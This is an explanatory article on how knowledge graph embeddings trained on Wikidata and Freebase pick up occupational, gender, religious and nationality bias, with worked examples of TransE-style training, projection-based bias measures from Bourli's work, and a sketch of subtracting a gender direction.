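# Occupational, gender, religious and nationality bias in knowledge graph embeddings: measurement and debiasing

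## Knowledge graph embeddings and what counts as bias in them

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as a network, in which the nodes are people, places, occupations and other things, and labelled links show how they relate. A knowledge graph embedding is a set of vectors, one for each thing and one for each kind of link, that a model learns from those facts and uses to predict missing ones. Many of the facts concern people, including their occupation, gender, religion, ethnicity and nationality. In 2019, researchers at Amazon reported that the vectors associate occupations with the other four characteristics, often in stereotyped ways. The literature that followed is small. Kraft and Usbeck (2022) found 18 peer-reviewed papers to review for *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, their survey of social bias at every stage of a knowledge graph's life.

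### Triples and the graphs that hold them

A knowledge graph is made up of triples, each consisting of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. Wiki Education's training module *Presenting facts, not context* shows how a sentence of biography can be turned into triples. Wikipedia's description of Marie Curie as a physicist and chemist who did research on radioactivity becomes (Marie Curie, occupation, physicist), (Marie Curie, occupation, chemist) and (Marie Curie, field of work, radioactivity). Wikidata uses identifiers in place of names, so the fact that Curie worked in chemistry is written as Q7186 P101 Q2329 (Lih, *Wikidata in brief*, 2018). Records also cover more than a person's work. The entry *Marie Curie* on literarybibliography.eu lists her as female, as a citizen of France, Poland and the Russian Empire, and as the wife of Pierre Curie. These facts can also be stored as triples,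 and a model trained on the graph learns from all of them together.

Wikidata, the graph behind those identifiers, dates from 2012. According to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*, it now has over 120 million items and more than 24,000 volunteers who check and extend it. Its size is a poor guide to how much it records about people. The Signpost (2026) reported that about a third of the items described scholarly articles, and that these split off from the main graph in January 2026. DBpedia, a related graph, takes its facts from the information boxes on Wikipedia pages.

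Freebase was the third large public graph. Metaweb launched it in 2007, and Google bought the company in 2010. Freebase eventually held more than 2.4 billion facts about 44 million subjects, according to an account from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Google announced its closure in December 2014 and donated the data to Wikidata, but researchers kept using the old copies. *CoDEx* (2020), which introduced a replacement benchmark drawn from Wikidata, described outdated Freebase subsets as still the most common test data for this kind of model.

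Most bias studies use one of those subsets. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues made FB15K in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (2013). Xu and Barbosa introduced FB3M in *Investigations on Knowledge Base Embedding for Relation Prediction and Extraction* (2018), and *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks* (2015) describes FB5M. For *Debiasing knowledge graph embeddings* (2020), Fisher, Mittal and colleagues also prepared a smaller version of Wikidata by dropping entities and relations with fewer than five observations.

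| Dataset | Entities | Relations | Triples | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K | 14,951 | 1,345 | 592,213 | Entities with at least 100 mentions in Freebase that also appear in a second database, Wikilinks |
| FB3M | about 3 million | about 6,600 | about 24 million | The Freebase entities with the most links to others |
| FB5M | 4,904,397 | 7,523 | 22,441,880 | A larger Freebase extract for question answering |
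| Wikidata (Fisher and colleagues) | about 20 million | about 1,100 | about 283 million | Wikidata without its rarest entities and relations |

FB15K contains many facts twice, once in each direction, so a model can often answer a test question by reversing a fact from its training data. Toutanova and Chen, in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*, derived a harder version, FB15k-237, which drops the redundant relations and keeps 237. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020) found that accuracy falls significantly once the easy questions are removed. FB15K and FB3M also favour well-connected entities, which for people presumably means the famous ones.

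### Training the vectors

Each entity and each relation starts with a vector of random numbers. For a true triple such as (Marie Curie, profession, chemist), the training program uses a formula called the score function to compute the triple's plausibility from its three vectors. It then makes false triples by replacing one entity with a random one, as in (Marie Curie, profession, banker) or (Paris, profession, chemist), and scores those too. It adjusts the vectors slightly so that the true triple scores higher and the false ones lower, and repeats this process over the whole graph many times.

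Teams use the scores to adjust the model in different ways. Bordes and colleagues paired each true triple with one false triple and adjusted the model only if the true triple's score wasn't better by a fixed margin. Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, used vectors of 200 numbers and 1,000 false triples for each true one. They passed the 1,001 scores through a softmax, which converts scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and trained the model to maximize the true triple's probability.

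Gender enters predictions about work because the graph also contains triples such as (Marie Curie, gender, female). Training on that triple adjusts the same vector that the model later uses to predict Curie's profession. As Fisher and colleagues explained in 2020, a model's ability to predict gender is not objectionable. But information about her gender is then available for every other prediction about her, and if most bankers in the graph are men, the model can reduce its training errors by scoring "banker" higher for men.

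The swapping step can add skew, because a randomly made triple is sometimes true. Replacing the head of (Pierre Curie, gender, male) with a random person from FB15K will often produce another man, since the dataset contains more men than women. Training then lowers the score of a true triple. The 2020 paper gives this as part of the reason women's scores for "female" were higher than men's scores for "male".

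### Score functions

Here h, r and t are the vectors of the head, the relation and the tail. TransE, which Bordes and colleagues proposed, treats a relation as a step, so adding the "profession" vector to the vector for Curie should give a point near "chemist". Its original form measures the error as a distance, ‖h + r − t‖, where smaller is better. Both papers by Fisher and colleagues use a dot-product form, (h + r) · t, where larger is better.

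Suppose each vector has only two numbers, Curie is at (0.8, 0.6) and the "profession" relation is (−0.8, 0.2). Their sum is (0, 0.8). With three invented positions for professions, the model would compute the following.

| Profession | Vector | Distance from (0, 0.8) | Dot product with (0, 0.8) | Distance from Curie herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chemist | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| banker | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 1.41 |
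| nurse | (1, 0) | 1.28 | 0.00 | 0.63 |

Both forms rank chemist first, banker second and nurse last. The rankings must match here because the squared distance equals ‖h + r‖² + ‖t‖² − 2(h + r) · t and every profession vector in the table has length 1, so only the dot product varies. If the tail vectors had different lengths, the rankings could differ.

The last column shows that nurse is the profession nearest to Curie's vector, yet the model predicts chemist. Fisher and colleagues used this kind of case in 2019 to argue that the plain distance between a person and a profession, which researchers had borrowed from work on word vectors, can mislead as a measure of bias. TransE never uses that distance to make predictions.

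*Graph-Embedding Empowered Entity Retrieval* (2025) notes that TransE has trouble when one head has many correct tails or many heads share a tail. Curie has at least three occupations, and h + r can't land exactly on all of them unless they share a position. With gender, many heads share one tail. If every woman's vector plus the "gender" vector landed exactly on "female", all the women in the graph would have the same vector, so the fit has to be approximate.

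DistMult, described in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (Yang, Yih and colleagues, 2014), replaces TransE's addition with multiplication. It multiplies the three vectors position by position and sums the products (h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + …). On a version of FB15K with only the frequent relations, DistMult ranked the correct tail in its top ten 46.7% of the time for relations that link one head to many tails, against 17.4% for TransE. For relations that link many heads to one tail, the two performed about equally, with 81.0% for DistMult and 83.2% for TransE. DistMult's weakness is that its score is symmetric in h and t, so (chemist, profession, Marie Curie) scores the same as the true triple (Marie Curie, profession, chemist).

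ComplEx fixes this by using complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. In *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016) kept DistMult's sum of products but flipped the sign of the tail's imaginary part before multiplying, then took the real part of the result, Re(Σ hₖ rₖ t̄ₖ). For example, with a single position where h = 1, r = i and t = i, the score is 1, and exchanging h and t changes it to −1. In a small artificial graph with one symmetric relation and one that never holds in both directions, DistMult got only the symmetric one right.

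### Link prediction and its accuracy measures

Link prediction means filling the gap in an incomplete triple such as (Marie Curie, profession, ?). The model scores and sorts candidate entities for the missing tail, and researchers record the rank of the correct answer. They do the same with the head missing. Papers on bias often summarize the ranks with two metrics. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank. Hits@k is the share of incomplete triples whose correct answer ranks in the top k. If a model ranks the correct answers for three incomplete triples 1st, 4th and 20th, its MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.43, and its hits@10 is two thirds.

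A person with several professions complicates the scoring. If someone is both a chemist and a physicist and the test answer is "chemist", a model that ranks "physicist" higher has made no mistake. Bordes and colleagues therefore proposed a filtered ranking, which removes the other answers that the dataset records as true. But the filter can't remove true answers that are missing from the graph, and *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* criticises the usual measures for penalising models that predict them. This could seriously distort the scores for people with thin records, since more facts about them are missing.

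Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare. For TransE on FB15K, Bordes and colleagues reported hits@10 of 47.1%, while Yang and colleagues reported 53.9%, an improvement they thought came mainly from a better optimiser. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues reported 87.1%, but on a test set that excluded triples stating a person's gender, ethnicity, religion or nationality. On FB3M and Wikidata, they also ranked each answer against 50,000 random entities instead of all entities, which makes the task easier. A drop in accuracy after debiasing is therefore meaningful only when compared with a baseline from the same experiment.

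### Three meanings of bias

A sensitive attribute is a recorded characteristic of a person that should not drive certain predictions. It can be acceptable in others. For example, few people would object to a model that uses nationality to guess which languages someone speaks. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues chose gender, ethnicity, religion and nationality as sensitive attributes, without claiming that the list was complete, and most later work uses at least some of them.

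Bias is harder to define. The 2019 paper defines it generally as an unfair prejudice for or against a person or group. It adds that ideas of fairness change, so a database can preserve associations that people now reject. Kraft and Usbeck define bias as a systematic and unfairly discriminating difference in how a model or dataset represents members of a group. Both definitions depend on a judgement of unfairness, which no formula supplies, and in practice the studies measure one of three narrower things.

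In work on knowledge graph embeddings, "bias" can mean three things. The first is a stereotyped association in the vectors, as when "banker" scores higher for a person because his vector encodes that he is a man. The second is unequal accuracy, as when the model predicts the professions of female bankers less accurately than those of male bankers. The third is in the graph itself, before any training, when it leaves out some groups or records them in less detail than others.

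These can occur separately. An accurate list of US presidents contains only men, and a model that learns from it will associate the office with men. Kraft and Usbeck use this case to separate factuality from fairness: the data describe the past correctly, but it would be false to infer that women cannot become president. Equal accuracy can also hide a stereotype. A model could have the same average error for men and women while doing well on male bankers and female nurses and badly on female bankers and male nurses. Predictions from vectors that encode no gender information might still be less accurate for women if the graph holds fewer facts about them. Formal fairness conditions, such as demographic parity, define some of these differences precisely.

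The studies don't always distinguish these meanings of bias. Fisher and colleagues gave unequal accuracy as one reason for their 2020 debiasing method, using the female banker as their example. But for their main results, they report accuracy across all test triples and the amount of sensitive information left in the vectors, which doesn't show whether predictions for female bankers improved.

### Harms and uses

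Kraft and Usbeck distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm is an unfair distribution of opportunities and resources, as when a recommendation system shows a well-paid job to fewer women. Representational harm covers insulting people, misrepresenting them or leaving them out. A graph with no entry for a notable woman chemist causes representational harm even if nobody trains a model on it.

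Researchers took an interest in the vectors because of their applications. Search engines that return entities instead of documents can use TransE or ComplEx vectors to improve their rankings. Trouillon and colleagues list recommendation and question answering among the applications of large knowledge graphs, and Wikimedia Deutschland counts well-known voice assistants among the users of Wikidata. Fact checking is perhaps the clearest example of how a stereotyped vector could cause harm. Fisher and colleagues argued in 2019 that if a program scores each new triple before adding it to the database, it will be less likely to accept that a woman is a politician than that a man is, and the graph will then under-record women politicians further.

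The 2019 paper also raised concerns about language models, because several teams had begun to feed knowledge graph vectors into them. Researchers had already found that bias in word vectors led to errors in machine translation and in working out whom a pronoun refers to, and the paper argued by analogy that graph vectors would probably behave the same way. It ran no experiments on a language model, a fact checker or any other application.

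## Which people and occupations the graphs record

Most of the people in Wikidata are men. The newest count comes from Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, who downloaded records of 6.5 million people in August 2026. Among those with a stated gender, 71.27% were male, 28.71% female and 0.02% trans or nonbinary. (Wikidata gives trans men and trans women values of their own, separate from "male" and "female".)

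Earlier counts found fewer women. *Visual Gender Biases in Wikipedia* (Beytía, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) used a list of 6.22 million people from February 2020. About 70% were men, 20% were women and nearly 10% had no stated gender, so women were about 22% of those with a stated gender. *Wikidata and Gender Equity in Publishing* reports a count from May 2022 that put women at 18%.

Editing alone is unlikely to have moved women's share from 22% to 18% and then to 29% in six years. Klein, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring the Gender Gap with Wikidata Human Gender Indicators*, found it rising by about half a percentage point a year. The counts probably cover different sets of people, and Kronk's may be incomplete. *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023) reported 4.2 million citizenship statements in Wikidata and another 4.6 million people without one,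 which implies more than 8 million people if most have a single nationality. The safest estimate is that women make up between a fifth and three tenths of the total.

Too few people are recorded with a gender other than male or female for most statistical analysis. Beytía and colleagues found only 1,223, spread over many values. Das and Soni (2025) left them out of their analysis in *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* for this reason, as did several other teams.

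### Occupation, country and birth date

Women's share varies widely by occupation. In Kronk's data, women are 11.2% of physicists, 14.8% of computer scientists, about half of opera singers and 81.4% of nurses. The overall share therefore depends on which occupations have the most entries. *Quantifying the Gap* (Zhang and Terveen, 2021) examined 141,562 US citizens born in 1950 or later. They had 1,392 occupations, but in every five-year birth group the five most common covered at least 30% of people. Those five nearly always included American football and baseball players, who were more than 99% male. Actors were close to evenly split between men and women.

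In the same data, women made up 20 to 25% of people born between 1950 and 1990 and about 42% of those born in 2000. But the data included fewer than 300 people born in 2000, and singers and actors made up a larger share of the youngest group.

Klein and colleagues found in January 2016 that women were close to 28% of the people recorded for China, Korea and Japan, 22% for Russia and 19% for the United States. A higher share of women doesn't necessarily make the record less stereotyped. The share of women among biographies on Japanese Wikipedia rose by four percentage points in about 16 months, which Japanese editors attributed to articles about idols, models and celebrities.

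### Race and citizenship in science and engineering

Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter (2021), in *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata*, compared people in Wikidata with the world's population. Wikidata records ethnicity but has no separate field for race, so they sorted the 50 most common ethnicities into races by hand. They also grouped the 50 most common countries of citizenship into regions by hand.

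| Group | World population | Everyone in Wikidata with the attribute | Scientists | Software developers | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 17.8% | 37.6% | 84.0% | 44.1% | 70.7% |
| Black | 14.8% | 18.6% | 9.1% | 17.0% | 14.7% |
| Asian | 31.1% | 39.4% | 1.1% | 20.3% | 6.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 24.6% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 15.3% | 6.8% |
| European citizens | 8.8% | 57.1% | 71.1% | 68.1% | 66.8% |
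| North American citizens | 5.5% | 16.5% | 15.4% | 19.9% | 19.5% |

Shaik and colleagues concluded that Wikidata under-represents every race except white people. Their figures support this for scientists and engineers, but the Black and Asian shares of Wikidata as a whole are above the paper's figures for the world population. The racial categories are also questionable. The comparison data classify nearly a quarter of the world's people as Middle Eastern by race, while the paper's breakdown by country puts the Middle East at under 6%. The racial breakdown of software developers is consistent with a sample of only 59 people: 26 white, 12 Asian, 10 Black, 9 Middle Eastern and two others.

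The citizenship results are better supported. Kronk also found that Western Europe and North America were heavily overrepresented, with about 53% of citizenship statements but 14% of the world's population. Neither study compares the scientists in Wikidata with the world's scientists, so they can't show how much of the imbalance Wikidata adds to existing inequality in science.

### Sparse records of ethnicity and religion

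Klein and colleagues measured how often Wikidata records each attribute, as did Kronk. *Knowledge Base Completion via Search-Based Question Answering*, by West, Gabrilovich and colleagues, reports that 99% of people in Freebase had no known ethnicity. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) cites a Google finding that 75% of people in Freebase had no known nationality.

| Share of people with the attribute | Wikidata, January 2016 | Wikidata, August 2026 | Freebase |
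|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 96.5% | 80.3% | no figure |
| Citizenship or nationality | 58.2% | 38.3% | 25% |
| Ethnicity | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1% |

Neither Wikidata audit counted religion. The nearest substitute is *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025), which examined GPTKB, a graph that researchers extracted from a language model. GPTKB records a gender for 270,694 subjects, a religion for 81,675 and an ethnicity for 49,799. It is a different kind of graph, so its counts are weak evidence of how often Wikidata or Freebase records religion.

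Policy explains part of the gap for ethnicity. Wikidata asks editors for a "VERY high standard of proof" for this field, according to the field description reproduced in *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023). At Kronk's rates, an occupation with 1,000 people would have about 800 with a stated gender but only 12 with a stated ethnicity, and those 12 might belong to half a dozen groups.

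Uneven recording is a worse problem than small samples because more data of the same kind won't fix it. In *A Novel Method for Analysing Racial Bias* (2023), researchers filled in missing ethnicities for prominent Americans by hand and found more gaps among white people. Editors apparently tend to note an ethnicity when it seems remarkable. Kronk's figures for sexual orientation are an extreme example. Only 0.2% of people have an entry, and three quarters of those entries are for people who aren't heterosexual.

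Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning that a value's chance of being absent depends on the value itself. Kronk's tests suggested this pattern for ethnicity and sexual orientation but not for gender, citizenship or occupation. No test on the recorded data alone can prove the pattern, however. The review *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025) notes that race is also hard to separate from geography and culture.

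Even nationality can be sparsely recorded for people in some occupations. In *DIVINWD*, Saletti, Consonni and colleagues (2026) assigned nationalities to research article authors in Wikidata. They had to guess 88% of these nationalities from the author's name because Wikidata had no citizenship entry.

### Where the skew comes from

Some of the skew predates the databases, because societies kept women out of many of the positions that make a person notable, and an accurate record reflects that. Zhang and Terveen tried to work out how much Wikidata's editors add to it. For five academic professions, including chemistry and economics, they compared women's share of the US workforce, of the winners of professional societies' awards, and of the people in Wikidata. Women's share was far lower among award winners and Wikidata entries than in the workforce. The shares for award winners and Wikidata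 entries didn't differ significantly, though with only five professions the test could have missed a moderate difference. Female award winners were also about as likely as male ones to have an entry. In these fields, most of the gap therefore seems to arise before editors choose whom to add.

Sport differs because editors have given enormous space to sports that men dominate. This may reflect public attention or the editors' own interests. Koren (2025), in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, puts women at roughly 10 to 15% of Wikipedia's editors, and Beytía and colleagues cite research showing that editors write proportionally more about people of their own gender.

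Klein and colleagues argue that Wikipedia's notability rules, which decide who merits an article, work against women because they generally require a position of power. Beytía and colleagues found that most of the male bias arises when editors choose whom to write about. In the ten languages they studied, women's share of biographies ranged from 14.7% (Russian) to 22.5% (Hindi), but the articles about women were on average of higher quality than those about men. But *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reports a recent study which found that, since 2022, female biology professors have been more likely than male ones to have a Wikipedia biography.

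Bulk imports also affect which occupations are common in the graph. Kraft and Usbeck report that "researcher" is the most frequent occupation in Wikidata, though only about 2% of people in the United States are researchers. Imports of publication data look like a better explanation than the one they suspect, reporting bias, which is the habit of writing down what is unusual and leaving out what is ordinary. Saletti and colleagues extracted 867,392 scholarly article authors from Wikidata. They suggest that Europeans may be over-represented in this group because source databases hold more structured data about them.

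Graphs that software builds from text can pick up further errors. Kraft and Usbeck describe a test in which CoreNLP, a program that finds names in sentences, made more mistakes on women's names than on men's. In another comparison, several such programs did worse on average with non-white names. A third study found that OpenNRE, which extracts relations between people and things, recognised marriages more reliably for men. All three tested the software on prepared sentences, so they don't show how many people are missing from a real graph because of these errors. For Wikidata, the choices of editors and importers probably matter more.

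### From counts to vectors

The formulas for the training updates show how skewed counts produce the association between gender and profession that Fisher and colleagues described.

Take the dot-product form of TransE with softmax training, and suppose that "female" is the only false answer the program tries. If h is the person's vector, m is "male" and f is "female", one training step changes h to

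h + η(1 − p)(m − f)

where η is the step size and p is the probability that the model currently gives to "male". The man's vector moves along the line from "female" to "male", in steps that shrink as the model becomes confident. For a woman, the movement is in the opposite direction.

When the model trains on (person, profession, banker), the program makes false triples by replacing the person with random people. Each step moves the "banker" vector towards the true banker's vector and away from the average of all the candidates' vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose the first coordinate of every vector encodes gender, with men at 0.8 and women at −0.8, and all candidates start out equally probable. If 90% of bankers are men, their average first coordinate is 0.64. If 70% of the random people are men, their average is 0.32. The first coordinate of "banker" therefore grows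 by 0.32 times the step size, on average. With a step size of 1 and a starting value of zero, a man would then score about 0.51 higher for "banker" than a woman whose vector is otherwise identical (0.8 × 0.32 − (−0.8 × 0.32)).

This step depends on the difference between bankers and everyone else in the graph. If bankers were 70% male like the rest, the two averages would cancel and the step would create no association. An occupation with equal numbers of men and women would become associated with women, because men outnumber women in the rest of the graph. Kronk's shares imply that a man in Wikidata is about 3.2 times as likely as a woman to be a physicist, while a woman is about 11 times as likely as a man to be a nurse. A woman is also about 2.5 times as likely as a man to be an opera singer, even though opera singers are evenly split.

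In practice, embedding vectors have hundreds of coordinates, and other facts about a person, such as an employer or an award, often predict profession better than gender does. Gender should matter most for people with few other recorded facts. Zhang and Terveen found that women's entries had slightly fewer statements than men's in the five academic professions they studied, averaging 18.4 compared with 19.7.

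Ethnicity and religion can enter the vectors in the same way, but only people with a recorded value contribute directly, so the choice of whom to label is itself a source of bias. In GPTKB, the label "African-American" appears almost exclusively on activists, jazz musicians, victims of hate crimes and politicians, mainly from the Reconstruction and civil rights eras. A model trained on those triples would learn to connect being African American with jazz and activism, even if the graph also contained thousands of African American accountants with no recorded ethnicity.

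## Measuring and subtracting a gender direction

If training moves "banker" towards men and "nurse" towards women, their vectors should differ along the line that separates "male" from "female". Researchers had already looked for such lines in word embeddings, which are vectors that a program learns for words from the text around them. In 2019, Fisher and colleagues argued that the tests for word embeddings don't suit graphs, but a year later another team adapted those tests to graphs, along with a method for removing the bias.

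### Tests for word vectors

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They used word vectors to reproduce biases that psychologists had found in people with the Implicit Association Test. The word version takes two sets of target words, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, such as career and family terms. It measures similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Each name w gets an association score:

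s(w) = average cosine with the career words − average cosine with the family words

The effect size is the male names' average score minus the female names' average score, divided by the standard deviation across all the names. If male names average 0.10, female names average −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the effect size is 1.5. A permutation test shuffles the names between the two sets many times and counts how often chance gives a difference that large. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

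In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took ten pairs of words, including she–he, woman–man and Mary–John, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. They then found the single direction that explained most of the variation in the ten differences and called it the gender direction. An occupation's projection on this direction measures how far its vector extends along it. When they projected occupations onto the simpler she–he axis, homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" end. These positions had a correlation of 0.51 with American crowd workers' judgments of how stereotyped the occupations were.

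They also searched for analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y". They scored each pair by cos(she − he, x − y) and considered only words whose vectors were no more than 1 apart, so that x and y would be related in meaning. At least half the raters judged 72 of the 150 top-scoring pairs appropriate, such as queen–king, and 29 stereotyped, such as nurse–surgeon. The ratings matter because the search selects pairs that differ along the gender direction, so it would return some even in a nearly unbiased embedding.

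### The graph versions

Bourli and Pitoura (2020) adapted the analogies and the gender direction to TransE in *Bias in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, and Bourli (2021) extended the work in a master's thesis with the same title. A graph makes the direction easier to find. Every woman links to one "female" entity and every man to one "male" entity, so the thesis simply subtracts one vector from the other:

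d = female − male

The projection score of an occupation o is the absolute value of o · d, where d is scaled to length 1. The thesis uses the occupation's cosine with "male" and "female" to decide which gender it leans toward. It measures religion, nationality and ethnicity bias the same way, using one chosen pair of values for each.

The analogy formula in the 2020 paper, as Kraft and Usbeck give it, includes the vector r for the relation "has occupation":

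S(x, y) = cos(a + r − b, x + r − y)

Here a and b are the two genders, and x and y are two occupations. Including r distorts the score because it shifts both sides of the comparison in the same direction. Suppose a − b, x − y and r all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The difference between the occupations then has nothing to do with gender, yet the score is 0.5. TransE doesn't require r in this comparison. It places people with occupation x near x − r and people with occupation y near y − r, and the difference between those positions is x − y.

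The thesis dropped r and went back to cos(a − b, x − y). It also set the maximum distance between x and y at 2. This limit excludes very few pairs, since even dentist and carpenter, the thesis's example of unrelated occupations, are only 1.4 apart.

The best analogy in the 2020 paper was "woman is to fashion model as man is to businessperson". In the thesis, "model" was the female occupation in four of the five best TransE analogies for gender, paired with film director, engineer, businessperson and composer. "Pope" was the Catholic occupation in all five for religion, paired with rabbi, scientist and physicist among others. Because each list mostly repeats one occupation, its five analogies are closer to one finding than to five. Kraft and Usbeck also point out that nobody rated how stereotyped the 2020 results were, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues had crowd workers rate theirs.

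### Projection results for four attributes

For gender, Bourli used part of Wikidata with 2.4 million entities, in which 83% of the people were men. For the other attributes, she used FB13, a small extract of Freebase with 75,043 entities and 13 relations. She trained vectors of 100 numbers with both TransE and TransH. TransH is a variant of TransE that first projects each entity onto a plane specific to the relation, so a person can have one position for gender and another for occupation.

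To compare the vectors with the data, she computed, for each occupation, the share of men who have it minus the share of women who have it. If 90 of 1,000 men and 80 of 100 women are teachers, the gap is 0.09 − 0.80 = −0.71, and teaching counts as a female occupation even though most teachers are men. The table lists the top two occupations for each group by this gap and by each model's projection score.

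| Group | Gap in the data | TransE projection | TransH projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | association football player, politician | bishop, antiquarian | association football player, politician |
| Female | actor, singer | softball player, netballer | actor, singer |
| Catholic | pope, politician | pope, cardinal | pope, politician |
| Jewish | rabbi, scientist | rabbi, scientist | scientist, physicist |
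| United States | lawyer, actor | American football player, attorney at law | businessperson, singer |
| United Kingdom | engineer, writer | philosopher, botanist | mathematician, philosopher |
| African American | musician, singer | musician, songwriter | musician, singer |
| German | scientist, philosopher | philosopher, mathematician | physicist, mathematician |

The projections broadly follow the data, except for gender in TransE. With TransH, the correlation between the gap and the projection was 0.86 for male occupations and 0.87 for female ones, but with TransE it was −0.14 and −0.07. Bourli attributed the weak TransE correlations to the model's trouble with one-to-many relations.

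The way Bourli measured the gap may be at least as important a cause. The gap is large only for common occupations. Nearly all bishops are men, but they are such a small share of the 1.7 million men in the data that the gap for "bishop" is close to zero. TransE's lists, with bishops and archbishops on one side and netballers and Playboy Playmates on the other, look like a reasonable ranking of occupations by gender imbalance. The score's sensitivity to popularity, which Bourli regarded as a strength, seems more like a defect in a measure of stereotyping, since an occupation doesn't become more stereotyped when more people take it up.

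The average sizes of the TransE projections are weaker evidence that the model had learned about gender. They were 0.07 for male occupations, 0.14 for female ones and 0.06 for those the thesis classed as neutral. If the vectors have length 1, a random direction in 100 dimensions would give an average of about 0.08. (Bolukbasi and colleagues also reported an average of 0.08 for occupation words, but in 300 dimensions, where chance gives about 0.05.) The direction in which the occupations lean is better evidence. About 75% of the 275 male occupations were closer to "male", and 98% of the 146 female ones were closer to "female".

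For religion, only 8 of the 19 Catholic occupations leaned towards Catholicism, while 27 of the 28 Jewish ones leaned towards Judaism. These results come from 753 Catholics and 522 Jews. The ethnicity results come from 602 African Americans and 166 Germans, an odd pair that mixes race with national origin. A direction between two values measures only the contrast between them, so the one from Catholicism to Judaism does not show how the model represents Muslims.

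### Whether the objection to distances applies

Fisher and colleagues objected to using the plain distance between a person and a profession because, as the Curie example showed, models don't use it for predictions. They added that this distance becomes less informative as models combine the person's and the relation's vectors in more complicated ways. This is a good argument against applying the association test directly to people and professions, but a much weaker one against a projection in TransE.

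In the dot-product form of TransE, person h has a score of (h + r) · p for profession p. Moving the person a distance s along the gender direction d changes the score to (h + r) · p + s(d · p). The added term is the projection d · p multiplied by the step length, and it does not depend on the relation vector r. Fisher and colleagues instead proposed an update-based score, which reduces to the same product for this form of TransE, apart from its sign and scale.

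Bourli used the distance form, in which the size of the change also depends on where the person is. However, if p and q are two professions, the same step changes the difference between their squared distances from h + r by 2s d · (q − p), whoever the person is. The projection therefore still shows which professions will gain relative to others in a person's ranking as the person moves along the gender direction. The actual scores can behave differently. In FB13 with TransE, Bourli's score had a correlation of 0.58 with the popularity of Catholic occupations, and Fisher and colleagues' score had none.

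For DistMult and ComplEx the objection holds, because the relation multiplies each coordinate before the model adds them up. Suppose a DistMult model has two coordinates, making someone "more male" adds 0.5 to both, and a profession is at (0.8, −0.2). The plain dot product is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, so the profession appears male. But if the occupation relation is (0.2, 1.5), the model's score changes by 0.08 − 0.15 = −0.07, which makes the profession slightly less likely for a man.

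### Whether the models amplify the skew

An association in the vectors might only reproduce the proportions in the data. To test whether a model exaggerates those proportions, Bourli ranked people by their scores for an occupation and looked at the top K. If 70% of the people recorded with that occupation are men, the top ten should contain seven men. A model that puts nine men there has amplified the skew.

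She did this for the five most skewed occupations of each group. The gap had assigned each occupation to a group, and that group's average share of the top ten rose in eight of sixteen comparisons (eight groups and two models), stayed the same in four and fell in four. The assigned group wasn't always the majority, since two of the five female occupations had more men than women. The largest increases were 28 percentage points for British occupations in TransH and 16 points for female occupations in TransE. Bourli concluded that the embeddings reinforce bias in many cases, and Kraft and Usbeck cite the 2020 paper as showing amplification.

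The evidence is weaker than that, because five top-ten lists have only 50 places in total. One person moves the average by two points, so the 16-point increase amounts to eight people. In the top-50 lists, the increase was only 0.4 points. The test can also miss amplification. For African American occupations, the expected share of African Americans in the lists was already 100%, so it couldn't rise.

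Bourli used ten artificial graphs for more control. Each had 100,000 people and 200 occupations that she had labelled male or female, and each place in an occupation went to the matching gender with a probability of 0.8. In the five graphs where 70% of the people were men, the TransE lists for many female occupations had more men than expected. The overall majority can thus skew predictions towards its own gender, even against an occupation's stereotype.

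### Subtracting the direction

If a word's projection onto the gender direction measures its bias, subtracting that projection should remove the bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted it from the vector of every word that isn't gendered by definition, then rescaled the vector to length 1. They also adjusted pairs such as grandmother and grandfather so that each neutral word was equally close to both. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 analogies to be stereotyped before these changes and 6% after.

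The graph version changes only the vectors of occupations:

o′ = o − λ(o · d)d

Setting λ to 1 subtracts the whole projection, which is hard debiasing. A value between 0 and 1 subtracts a fraction of it, which is soft debiasing. Bolukbasi and colleagues use a different soft method, which transforms all the vectors at once to balance reducing the gender component against preserving the original similarities between words. People's own vectors don't change here, so the model can still predict someone's gender, which adversarial training is meant to prevent. The method also works on finished embeddings without retraining.

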